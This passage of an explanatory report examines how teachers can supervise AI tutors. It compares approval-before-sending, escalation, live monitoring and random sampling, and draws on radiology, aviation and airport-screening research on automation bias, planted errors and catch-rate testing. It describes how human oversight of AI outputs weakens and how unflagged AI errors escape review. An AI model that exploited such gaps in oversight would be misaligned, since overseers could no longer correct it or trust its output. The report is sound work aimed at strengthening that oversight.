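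The successful studies showed radiologists the AI's opinion before they decided. MASAI showed the risk score, and PRAIM showed the "normal" label. Having the teacher judge before seeing the AI's opinion can therefore help with a good AI tutor, but a school should not expect it to make up for a poor one.

### The same orders in tutoring

The software can hide the AI tutor's draft until the teacher has named the student's misconception, so that the teacher's judgement comes first. Suppose a student expands 3(x + 4) as 3x + 4, and the AI drafts the reply "Nearly there! Check your arithmetic." A teacher who reads the draft first may approve it because nothing in it is false, but one who has just typed "only multiplied the first term" will notice that the draft doesn't mention this mistake.

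The teacher need not type a diagnosis for every message. When a chat starts with a wrong answer, as in the LearnLM trial, one diagnosis at the start would often be enough. If each takes ten seconds, a teacher handling 41 chats an hour would spend about seven minutes of that hour on them. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves the catch rate in tutoring, and a hurried teacher could type the same few words every time. Trying it would still take little time, and the school could compare the typed diagnoses with the drafts.

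An alert like PRAIM's could come after the teacher's decision. If a teacher approves a message that wrongly gives the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, a separate program could check the answer and prompt the teacher to look again. This would suit rare errors that software can easily verify. It would do little about hints that are correct but unhelpful, because software that could reliably recognise them could have been used to improve the draft before the teacher saw it.

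Showing the teacher a draft with the AI tutor's least certain sentences already highlighted is riskier. The highlights would help the teacher check those sentences but could lead them to skim the rest. Having the teacher approve a draft before it is sent has a similar weakness, as the experiments with wrong AI suggestions showed.

The AI tutor can also send routine replies itself and pass doubtful conversations to the teacher, which is usually called escalation. This makes much larger classes possible, but no teacher sees the routine replies before students do. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan, including the 30,464 with the lowest scores, so its results don't show that escalation is safe.

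### Sending the teacher to the right student

Escalation can direct a teacher to a student instead of a message. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to divide a tutor's time among students practising with maths software. If the tutor waits for requests, confident students tend to get most of the help. If the tutor visits everyone in turn, each student gets an equal share. The tutor can also use a dashboard to find students who seem stuck, whether or not they have asked for help.

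Holstein and colleagues tested Lumilo, a dashboard of this kind, with classroom teachers. According to Thomas and colleagues, teachers gave more of their attention to students who started with less knowledge, and students' learning gains tripled. The Lumilo study was too short to show whether teachers would keep following the display after a year. Thomas and colleagues' own study used a prototype dashboard at one school, while students at two others were visited in turn. Each school used different software, so the results can't show which approach was better.

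*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, a more recent study by Gurung, Gao and colleagues, tested a simpler rule. It followed 635 students at a US middle school who practised maths on IXL, a program that adapts its questions to the student. The students worked without human tutors in the autumn and with remote ones in the spring.

| | Students below the median on last year's state test | Students at or above it |
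|---|---|---|
| Who starts the conversation | The tutor | The student |
| Students per tutor | About 4 | About 10 |
| Tutor's time per student in a 30-minute session | About 7.5 minutes | 1–3 minutes |

In the spring, students close to the median spent 25% more time on the work, became proficient in 36% more skills and made 61% more progress on a standardised test than in the autumn. No group went without human tutors in the spring, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

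Among students close to the cutoff, the two kinds of tutoring gave similar results. Students further below it appeared to gain more from tutors who approached them, though this result was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.065). The weaker students got several times as much of a tutor's time, so the benefit may come as much from the extra time as from the tutor making the first approach.

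The human tutors in these studies were helping students, and nobody measured whether they caught the software's mistakes. The findings support sending teachers to struggling students to help them learn. For oversight, they mainly suggest that a teacher who waits for requests will see an unrepresentative set of conversations, because a student who believes a wrong hint has no reason to ask for help.

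### Errors the AI does not recognise

The weak point of escalation is that the AI chooses what the teacher sees. If the AI doesn't detect that a message is wrong, it will treat the conversation as routine, and even an attentive teacher won't see the conversation.

Cancer screening data show that this problem can persist after an AI is upgraded. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI that scores scans from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which came to light after screening, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier scan, so no version could flag them all. Even so, a school should be wary of judging an escalation system by how well it flags errors that teachers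 already notice.

The overall catch rate is the share of faulty conversations that the AI escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the teacher catches. Suppose an AI tutor holds 1,000 conversations a week, 40 of them with a serious fault. It escalates 100 conversations, including 24 of the faulty ones. If the teacher catches 75% of those 24, or 18, the overall catch rate is 45%.

| | Escalated | Not escalated |
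|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 900 |
| Faulty conversations | 24 | 16 |
| Faults the teacher catches | 18 | 0 |

The teacher has caught 18 of the 40 faults, or 45%. A school that looked only at escalated conversations would put the figure at 75%, because those conversations contain only 24 of the faults. More training for the teacher could raise the true figure to 60% at most, because the other 16 faults are never escalated.

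Some of them would surface if the system also used signals that don't depend on the AI's assessment of its own messages. One of the dashboards that Thomas and colleagues describe shows how long a student has been idle and how much progress they have made. It would show when a misleading hint leaves a student stuck, but probably not when the AI praises a wrong answer, because the student then moves on without trouble.

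The escalation threshold also needs checking after launch. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 working sites, the new scans differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting. An AI tutor tuned on one school's students might likewise escalate far too often or too rarely at another. A sudden change in weekly escalations is a reason to investigate.

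None of this shows how many faults remain among the unflagged conversations, so somebody has to read a random sample of them. If a teacher reads 50 of the 900 each week, the sample will contain about one of the 16 faults on average and none in about 40% of weeks, so a single week without faults is weak evidence that few faults remain. Over four weeks the teacher reads 200. If four of those are faulty, the best estimate is 2%, or 18 faulty conversations a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 45. That is imprecise, but it is enough for the school to know that there may be as many unflagged faults as escalated ones.

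If teachers pick the conversations themselves, as the Saarland tutors could, their findings can't represent the other 850. Mixing the sampled conversations with the escalated ones, without labels, also helps keep the teacher from assuming the sampled ones are "probably fine". In the example, about one in six of the mixed conversations would be faulty, enough to keep the teacher looking for errors.

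Sampling comes too late for the student who received the wrong message, unless the teacher can send a correction. It is mainly useful for finding mistakes the AI keeps making, so that the supplier can fix them or add a rule that escalates them.

### Matching the arrangement to the conditions

No trial has compared these arrangements in tutoring, so the recommendations below are starting points for schools. They draw on the screening evidence and the limits on a teacher's time worked out earlier.

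| Conditions | Recommended arrangement | Additional safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| New AI tutor, version or topic with an unknown error rate | Approval before sending, with no more than three chats per teacher | The teacher names the misconception before seeing the draft |
| Measured, low error rate and mistakes that are easy to correct | The AI replies directly and escalates doubtful conversations | A weekly random sample of the rest |
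| One teacher with a class of 30 | Live monitoring, with a display of students who seem stuck | Visits to students who have not asked for help, and a random sample of logs |
| Facts or sums that software can verify | Any of the above, plus a separate checking program | An alert only when a wrong message is about to go out |
| Marks that count towards a grade | The teacher marks without seeing the AI's mark, at least for a random sample | A colleague settles large disagreements |
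| No teacher available during the conversation | Review afterwards of a random sample | A way to send students corrections |
| Possible sign that a child is at risk | An immediate alert to the safeguarding lead, whatever the arrangement | Teachers also report signs that the software has not flagged |

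## Keeping the reviewer's attention on the task

Whichever arrangement a school chooses, someone still has to read messages that are nearly always fine. Researchers have tested several ways to keep people checking in jobs like this, but mostly in sessions of an hour or two. A supervising teacher has to keep checking for a whole school year, so how long each effect lasts matters as well as how large it is.

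### Answering before the AI does

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make it harder to accept an AI's suggestion without thinking. The study analysed answers from 199 US adults, who looked at pictures of meals online and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. They had help from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

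In the three "forcing" designs, participants either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they pressed a button. In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
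|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs helped, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with them than with no AI. The three designs' results did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a delay or a button.

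Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people using the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they found the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with 72% for people using the ordinary designs. The gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing people to think first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. These participants were not experts on carbohydrates, so a maths teacher should lose less by thinking alone than they did.

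Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On average, they liked and trusted them only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. But people who rated a design as more likable or trustworthy tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A school that lets teachers choose the most pleasant interface may therefore get weaker checking.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only the first group improved significantly when the AI was wrong. On the simpler task of finding the ingredient, both groups improved by a similar amount. The study took about 15 minutes per person, so it can't show whether anyone would still be thinking first after three months.

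A more recent trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), compared doctors who saw a language model's analysis before writing their own with doctors who saw it afterward. Seventy US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone did about as well as either group, so seeing its answer early was mostly an advantage. The researchers did not insert errors, so the trial doesn't show which order better protects doctors from a wrong answer.

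It did show that doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system, and that the AI's supposedly independent analysis then tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI did. If a tutoring platform asks the teacher to name the misconception before seeing the draft, it should generate the draft before passing the teacher's answer to the AI tutor. Otherwise the tutor may repeat a teacher's mistake.

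A platform could ask for the diagnosis in a random fifth of chats to keep it from becoming another formality. That would also cut the time it takes from about seven minutes an hour to a minute and a half.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are meant to show reviewers where the AI's reasoning went wrong, but this works only if reviewers read them critically. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence. Adding a confidence score made no significant difference in their experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

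People can also over-rely on a system that they know is unreliable. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions.

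Yet these students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. A confidence score corrects what people believe about a system, but these students already doubted the aid and still did not check the gauges enough. They responded correctly to more events overall than the students without the aid, so it was worth using despite the errors.

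The best recent result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no AI. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were right 5.0 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

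However, the step-by-step advice was right in 16 of the 20 cases and the brief advice in 15. The extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points between the two groups. The reasoning may still have helped radiologists spot mistakes, but the experiment does not separate that benefit from the benefit of better advice. It also tested only one set of cases, as did the follow-up trial of accuracy ratings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 physicians evaluated six cases each.

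On a tutoring platform, the most useful explanation is probably one the teacher can compare with the student's work. A teacher can easily check "The student added the numerators and the denominators" if the working is beside it, but can't easily check "This hint encourages deeper understanding." Confidence scores also need to be tested before teachers see them. If the AI tutor is "95% confident" in 1,000 drafts, about 50 should be faulty.

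### False images at the airport

Airports have the longest experience of keeping people alert for things that almost never appear. Many use threat image projection, which works like this:

1. The software adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
2. A security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was a false image.
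3. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it.
4. If the officer does not respond in time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data Forassessing Individual Screener Performance*.

Adding false threat images to scans of bags at airport security makes threats less rare and gives officers feedback that they would hardly ever get from real bombs. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million false images that 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had a false image. The share that officers detected rose over time, reaching about 90% in the later years.

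This technique has a much longer record than any other here, and the record shows no sign of the decline a school would fear. But every officer at the airport worked with false images, so there is no comparison group. The officers may have improved through training or experience, or they may have learned to recognise the false images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year.

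Some false images also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 officers and found that they spotted a false item more easily when it lined up oddly with the rest of the bag. The overall effect was small. Without such flaws, officers at the airport would have missed about 12.8% of the false images instead of 11.7%. A planted error on a tutoring platform could also be easier to spot if someone writes it in a style the AI tutor never uses.

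Laboratory experiments give a better idea of what adding targets does. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had small groups search for a letter or a simulated tumour that appeared in 4% of images. They then added enough images with targets to raise the share to 44%. People found more of the simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to say "yes", but not clearly better at telling a tumour from a harmless spot. Chen and Howe therefore advised against trying the method in clinics, where a false alarm can mean further tests for a healthy woman.

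In tutoring, a false alarm usually leads only to a needless edit. Suppose a teacher reviews 1,000 drafts, 20 of them faulty, and planted errors raise the catch rate from 60% to 75% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The teacher catches three more errors and changes about 29 more sound drafts, which takes about ten minutes at 20 seconds each. If a missed error wastes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, catching three more saves an hour, which justifies the extra editing. It would not if the needless edits made good hints worse.

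The planted errors need to cover every kind of error the school wants teachers to catch. Chen and Howe describe an earlier luggage-search experiment in which people got better at finding a rare tool when other tools appeared often, but seeing a water bottle often did not help them find a rare gun. Similarly, a teacher who sees planted arithmetic mistakes every day may remain poor at noticing a hint that doesn't address the student's misconception.

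A school could instead concentrate the errors in short bursts. In one luggage experiment, researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, with targets in half the images, among 1,000 images where only 2% had one. People got feedback during the blocks, and they then missed targets no more often among the ordinary images than in the blocks. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies tested that improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. However, the effect wears off within a few dozen items, or about ten minutes for a teacher who approves a draft every 15 seconds.

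The type of feedback matters too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, and more so when they got feedback after every item. Caruso and colleagues think this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A platform should therefore tell teachers which planted errors they caught or missed, but not show a green tick each time they approve an error-free message.

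### Letting the AI fail during training

Experiencing a system's failures affects people more than being told it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some trainees experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later watched more carefully for unannounced faults and overlooked fewer of them. But both groups trusted the system's diagnoses equally and were equally likely to follow a wrong one.

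In a related experiment of the same size, seeing a diagnostic aid fail made people check its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. This may also help explain why Parasuraman and Manzey's review found training ineffective against automation bias in general.

A supervising teacher could train on 24 real conversations, deciding whether to approve each message and then seeing what, if anything, was wrong with it. Eight of the conversations might contain errors, spread across the kinds on the school's list. At 75 seconds per conversation, the session would take half an hour. The school would have to repeat it with new examples whenever the supplier replaced the model. These experiments tested people soon after training, so they don't show whether one session would still help months later.

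### Going back to manual work

Another way to restore attention is to hand the task back to the person temporarily. In a flight-simulator experiment similar to the 1993 one, participants spent three 30-minute sessions trying to catch failures that an automated engine monitor missed, while also doing other tasks. After 40 minutes, when everyone was detecting few failures, some participants had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had not done any manual monitoring. The experiment covered only the next 40 minutes of the task.

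A tutoring platform could stop showing the teacher AI drafts for ten minutes in every hour. At the rates from the LearnLM workload test, the teacher would complete about 40 chats an hour instead of 41. The teacher would have to keep fewer chats open during those ten minutes, because writing every message takes more attention. This time could also count towards the weekly hour of unaided tutoring recommended for preserving teachers' skills.

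### Holding reviewers responsible for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people who felt accountable for their performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students identified enemies with the help of an automated aid. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

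The result with professionals was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline-type pilots accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel responsible. If the feeling does help, an employer can't produce it just by telling people they are accountable.

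It also matters what a teacher is accountable for. A company that reports only each teacher's chats per hour holds teachers accountable for speed. Rewards can help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but that a target's frequency influenced people more than its reward did. A bonus for each error caught would also encourage teachers to report errors in messages that have none.

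A better version for a school might be a weekly conversation in which the teacher explains to a colleague two approvals and two edits chosen at random. Approvals are included because teachers let doubtful drafts through when they only have to justify edits. The conversation takes both people a quarter of an hour. The colleague should not just approve drafts alongside the teacher, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

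### Is the work itself the problem?

Most of these techniques assume that people stop checking because errors are rare or because the AI's answer influences them. People may also stop because the work is dull and seems to change nothing. The Saarland tutors found their task tedious and doubted that it had any effect. They reviewed only five conversations a week, so thousands of correct messages can't have worn them down.

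Research on job design offers an explanation. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite the psychologists Hackman and Oldham, who proposed that jobs motivate people when they offer variety, a complete piece of work, importance to others, some independence and feedback on results. Tutoring a student usually provides all five, but approving drafts can mean repeating one small step, with little choice about how to do it and without finding out what happened to the student. If this explanation is right, a compulsory prompt might make the problem worse by adding another dull step.

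Several of the results above fit this account and the others equally well. False images give airport officers feedback as well as more targets. Ten minutes of manual work adds variety. The pilots who felt responsible checked more, but those who only had responsibility imposed on them did not.

But dull or unimportant work can't be the whole explanation. Finding cancer is important work, and radiologists still missed many more cancers when cancers were rare. Participants in the 1993 flight-simulator study detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task, even though that was surely the most boring version of the job. Rare errors and competing tasks may explain why attention slips within an afternoon. But the simulator sessions lasted at most two hours, so dull work may still explain why people put in less effort as the term goes on.

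A school or tutoring company could find out by changing one thing at a time:

| Change or observation | Expected if rare errors are the cause | Expected if dull, fruitless work is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers meet more planted errors but get no feedback on them | The catch rate rises | The catch rate hardly changes |
| Corrections lead to visible fixes, with errors as common as before | The catch rate hardly changes | The catch rate rises |
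| Teachers start to miss more errors | They mainly miss the rare kinds | They miss all kinds, write shorter comments and open fewer logs |

In the second test, fixing the AI tutor also makes its errors rarer. The fix should improve teachers' checking if dull work is the problem, but worsen it if rarity is the problem. The company would therefore have to plant enough extra errors to keep the total the same as before.

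The clearest test would randomly assign teachers to four groups for a full term. One group would get more planted errors, one would see its corrections lead to fixes, one would get both, and one would get neither. Comparing the share of errors each group caught early and late in the term would show which change slowed the decline. No such trial appears to exist for people who supervise AI tutors, and the experiments on prompts, explanations and failure training did not vary whether people's corrections led to fixes.

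Until somebody runs a study, visible fixes are the safer choice. A prompt that fails to improve a teacher's attention only wastes the teacher's time, but a correction that removes a bad hint about negative numbers helps students even if the teacher becomes no more attentive.

### A weekly routine

The routine below is for a teacher who supervises an AI tutor for an hour a day, five days a week, and approves its messages before they are sent. Nobody has tested this combination, so the timings are a first attempt.

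| Activity | When | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 20 practice messages, half of them faulty, with immediate feedback | Start of Monday | 10 |
| Supervise up to three chats at once | Two 20-minute spells a day, Monday to Thursday | 160 |
| Tutor by chat without the AI's drafts | Ten minutes between those spells | 40 |
| Talk to students whose chats went badly | Last ten minutes, Tuesday to Thursday | 30 |
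| Read six randomly chosen conversations, naming the misconception before seeing the AI's reply | Friday | 30 |
| See what happened to earlier corrections and choose a fault to report to the supplier | Friday | 15 |
| Explain two approvals and two edits to a colleague | Friday | 15 |
| **Total** | | **300** |

The spells last 20 minutes because attention to rare targets fades quickly. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, performance on such tasks often falls within 30 minutes, and airport officers with a high workload got worse after ten minutes. Officers at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. If teachers' catch rates fall before 20 minutes, the spells should be shorter.

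With three chats open and a message a minute in each, the teacher would review about 480 drafts a week. Planting errors at the airport's rate of about 3% would add 14 faulty drafts. As at the airport, the platform would remove each planted error after the teacher responded and then show the real draft. At 20 seconds each, the extra checks would take about five minutes a week, and a few students would wait slightly longer for a reply.

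The main drawback of the routine is that the teacher helps fewer students by chat. At the chat lengths in the LearnLM workload test, the teacher would complete about 94 supervised chats and, with two open at a time, 20 unaided ones. Five hours of continuous supervision would allow about 176. If a company pays by the chat, its contract should also cover the routine's other activities.

A school that can't do the whole routine could drop Monday's practice set first, because its effect on attention may wear off within minutes. It should keep the Friday review of earlier corrections, which is how a teacher's work improves the AI tutor for every student. A teacher who only reads logs should do the practice set immediately before reading, and use the supervision time to read more conversations and talk to the students in them.

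## Testing whether the oversight still works

A school can follow a routine like this all year and still not know whether its teachers catch the AI tutor's errors. The platform usually reports how many messages teachers approve, how much they edit, how long they take and perhaps how satisfied they are. Any of these measures can change for good or bad reasons.

| Change | Encouraging explanation | Worrying explanation |
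|---|---|---|
| Approval rate rises | The AI tutor has improved | Teachers have stopped reading closely |
| Teachers edit more | They are finding more errors | The drafts have got worse, or teachers are polishing sound ones |
| Time per message falls | Teachers know what to look for | Teachers are skimming |
| Satisfaction rises | The drafts help teachers do a good job | The work feels easier because teachers check less |

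Hospitals that use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients have the same problem. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, which commonly measured message length and edit distance (roughly, the number of characters changed). Many clinicians felt less burdened, although the measured time savings were inconsistent. An analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves. Heavy editing may therefore mean the drafts are poor, and it doesn't show that the doctor found everything wrong with them.

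The next table compares two invented teachers who each review 1,000 messages, 20 of which contain an error.

| | Teacher D | Teacher E |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Average time per message | 14 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the work | 3 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Errors corrected (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Sound messages changed (of 980) | 14 | 26 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |

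Teacher E takes longer and enjoys the work more, but lets through four times as many errors. Most of E's edits polish messages that were already fine.

A compliance checklist would not distinguish these two teachers either. It might ask whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button, two examples Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, and both teachers could pass. They also describe an alternative test, which has overseers monitor a system for a set time and records whether they detect its faulty outputs and override them correctly. They warn that this takes money and expertise, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it. A school and its tutoring company can still run a small version of this test.

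### Running the test

1. **Define the errors and the pass mark.** The school uses its written list of tutoring errors and decides in advance what catch rate it needs. The UK's data protection regulator, in ICO's *Human review*, likewise expects organisations that test human review to document the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance.
2. **Collect known errors.** Someone who doesn't supervise the AI tutor gathers real mistakes that its current version has made, covering each kind on the list.
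3. **Plant them.** The software adds these errors to the review queue at random moments. The company should first check on dummy student accounts that the software really blocks them, since a failed block would teach a child something false.
4. **Record the response.** A planted error counts as caught only if the teacher marks it as an error and the correction would put it right. Teachers also label their other edits "error" or "preference", so that deleting an emoji doesn't count as a false alarm.
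5. **Re-review a blind sample.** A second teacher reads a random sample of approved messages, mixed with messages that the first teacher marked as errors, without knowing which are which. The sample includes a few known errors to show how much the second teacher misses.
6. **Repeat every month.** The first round belongs in the first week, because checking may lapse within days. The school should also retest after a software update or an increase in the number of chats per teacher.

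Planting errors has to be done differently under other arrangements. If teachers monitor conversations live, the software would have to show the planted error only on the teacher's screen and keep any correction the teacher sends from reaching the student. If teachers review conversations afterwards, the company can plant errors in copies, but it must keep teachers' comments on those copies out of the process that revises the AI tutor. If the AI escalates doubtful conversations, teachers can't catch errors in the ones it doesn't escalate, so the company should also run the known errors through the escalation software.

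To test how teachers respond to signs that a child is at risk, the school should run a separate, announced exercise with invented pupils. A fake disclosure in a real pupil's chat could set off a real child protection response.

### How many errors the test needs

Waiting for natural errors would take too long. The LearnLM team counted five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. At that rate, a school would need about 36,000 drafts to collect 50 errors, which would take one teacher 75 weeks at the 480 drafts a week in the routine above. Planting 14 errors a week would give the school 56 in four weeks.

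Fifty planted errors are enough to detect a large decline. If a group of teachers catches 40 of 50 in October and 30 of 50 in March, the combined catch rate is 70%, and the usual test for comparing two proportions gives

*z* = (0.80 − 0.60) / √(0.70 × 0.30 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 2.2

If nothing had changed, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so this fall is probably real. Its size is very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38 percentage points. A test this small will also miss many real declines. If the true catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, two samples of 50 would show a significant difference only about 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the school would need about 290 planted errors in each period.

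These calculations treat each planted error as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates the evidence if one inattentive teacher accounts for most of the misses. Testing each teacher separately can produce false alarms, because among ten teachers who haven't changed, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one will appear to have got significantly worse.

Buser and colleagues calculated how reliably the false images separate better airport officers from worse ones, which shows how much data an airport needs before judging an individual. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and the rest is luck. The table gives their average reliabilities and how long it would take to collect the same amount of data on a teacher at 14 planted errors a week.

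| Reliability | Suitable use | False images per officer | Equivalent for a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 | 9 weeks |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about an individual | 214 | 15 weeks |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about an individual | 481 | 34 weeks |

Teachers may differ from one another more or less than airport officers do, which would change these numbers. But a school shouldn't act against a teacher because of one bad month.

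The blind re-review also needs a large sample. If the second teacher reads 300 approved messages and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company that sends 10,000 approved messages a week could be sending nearly 100 faulty ones even if the audit found none.

The re-review can also give a rough catch rate for natural errors. Suppose the teachers approve 1,800 messages in a month and correct 54 others that the second teacher agrees were wrong. In a sample of 300 approved messages, the second teacher finds six errors, or 2%, which suggests about 36 among all 1,800. The teachers then caught 54 of roughly 90 errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 80%, so this rate is too imprecise to replace the catch rate for planted errors and is mainly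 useful as a check on it. If teachers catch 95% of planted errors and about 60% of natural ones, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

### Worse judgement or more reluctance?

A falling catch rate can mean that teachers have become worse at telling good messages from bad, or that they now need stronger evidence before they call a message wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is the person's tendency to report an error given how strong the evidence for one seems. They argue that the theory also covers unfair outputs if someone first chooses a standard of fairness. Judging pace and tone in tutoring also requires a standard. For example, a school has to decide how many questions are too many before it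 can score a teacher's response as a hit or a miss.

In signal detection theory, each message gives the teacher some impression of wrongness. Faulty messages produce stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. The teacher sets a threshold and objects to anything above it. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas, where *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false alarm rate:

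*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, and a spreadsheet can calculate it with NORM.S.INV. Sensitivity, *d*′, is higher when the person is better at telling faulty messages from sound ones. The threshold, *c*, is zero when the person leans neither way and positive when the person is reluctant to object.

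In October, the invented group above caught 40 of 50 planted errors. Suppose it also wrongly marked 15 of 300 error-free messages as errors. Then *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d*′ is about 2.5 and *c* is 0.4. The group's catch rate in March was 60%, but explaining the difference requires the false alarm rate for March too.

| | October | March, if false alarms fell | March, if they didn't |
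|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Sound messages marked as errors | 15 of 300 | 4 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Threshold (*c*) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If false alarms fell, the teachers can still tell good messages from bad as well as before but are more reluctant to object, perhaps because errors have become rarer or the school now requires a written reason for every correction. If false alarms stayed the same, the teachers have become worse at telling the messages apart, perhaps because they have less time or a new version of the AI tutor makes unfamiliar mistakes. With samples this small, each *d*′ is uncertain by about half a point either way, so a school should look for the same pattern over several months.

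Measuring only the response to planted errors would be seriously misleading, because a teacher who objected to every message would score 100%. Wixted gives the example of a memory test that shows people only faces they have seen before, on which someone with no memory of the faces can get full marks by always answering "yes". Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarm rates for airport security officers because the officers also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system recorded only totals. In tutoring, the "error" and "preference" labels prevent this problem by separating the two kinds of objection.

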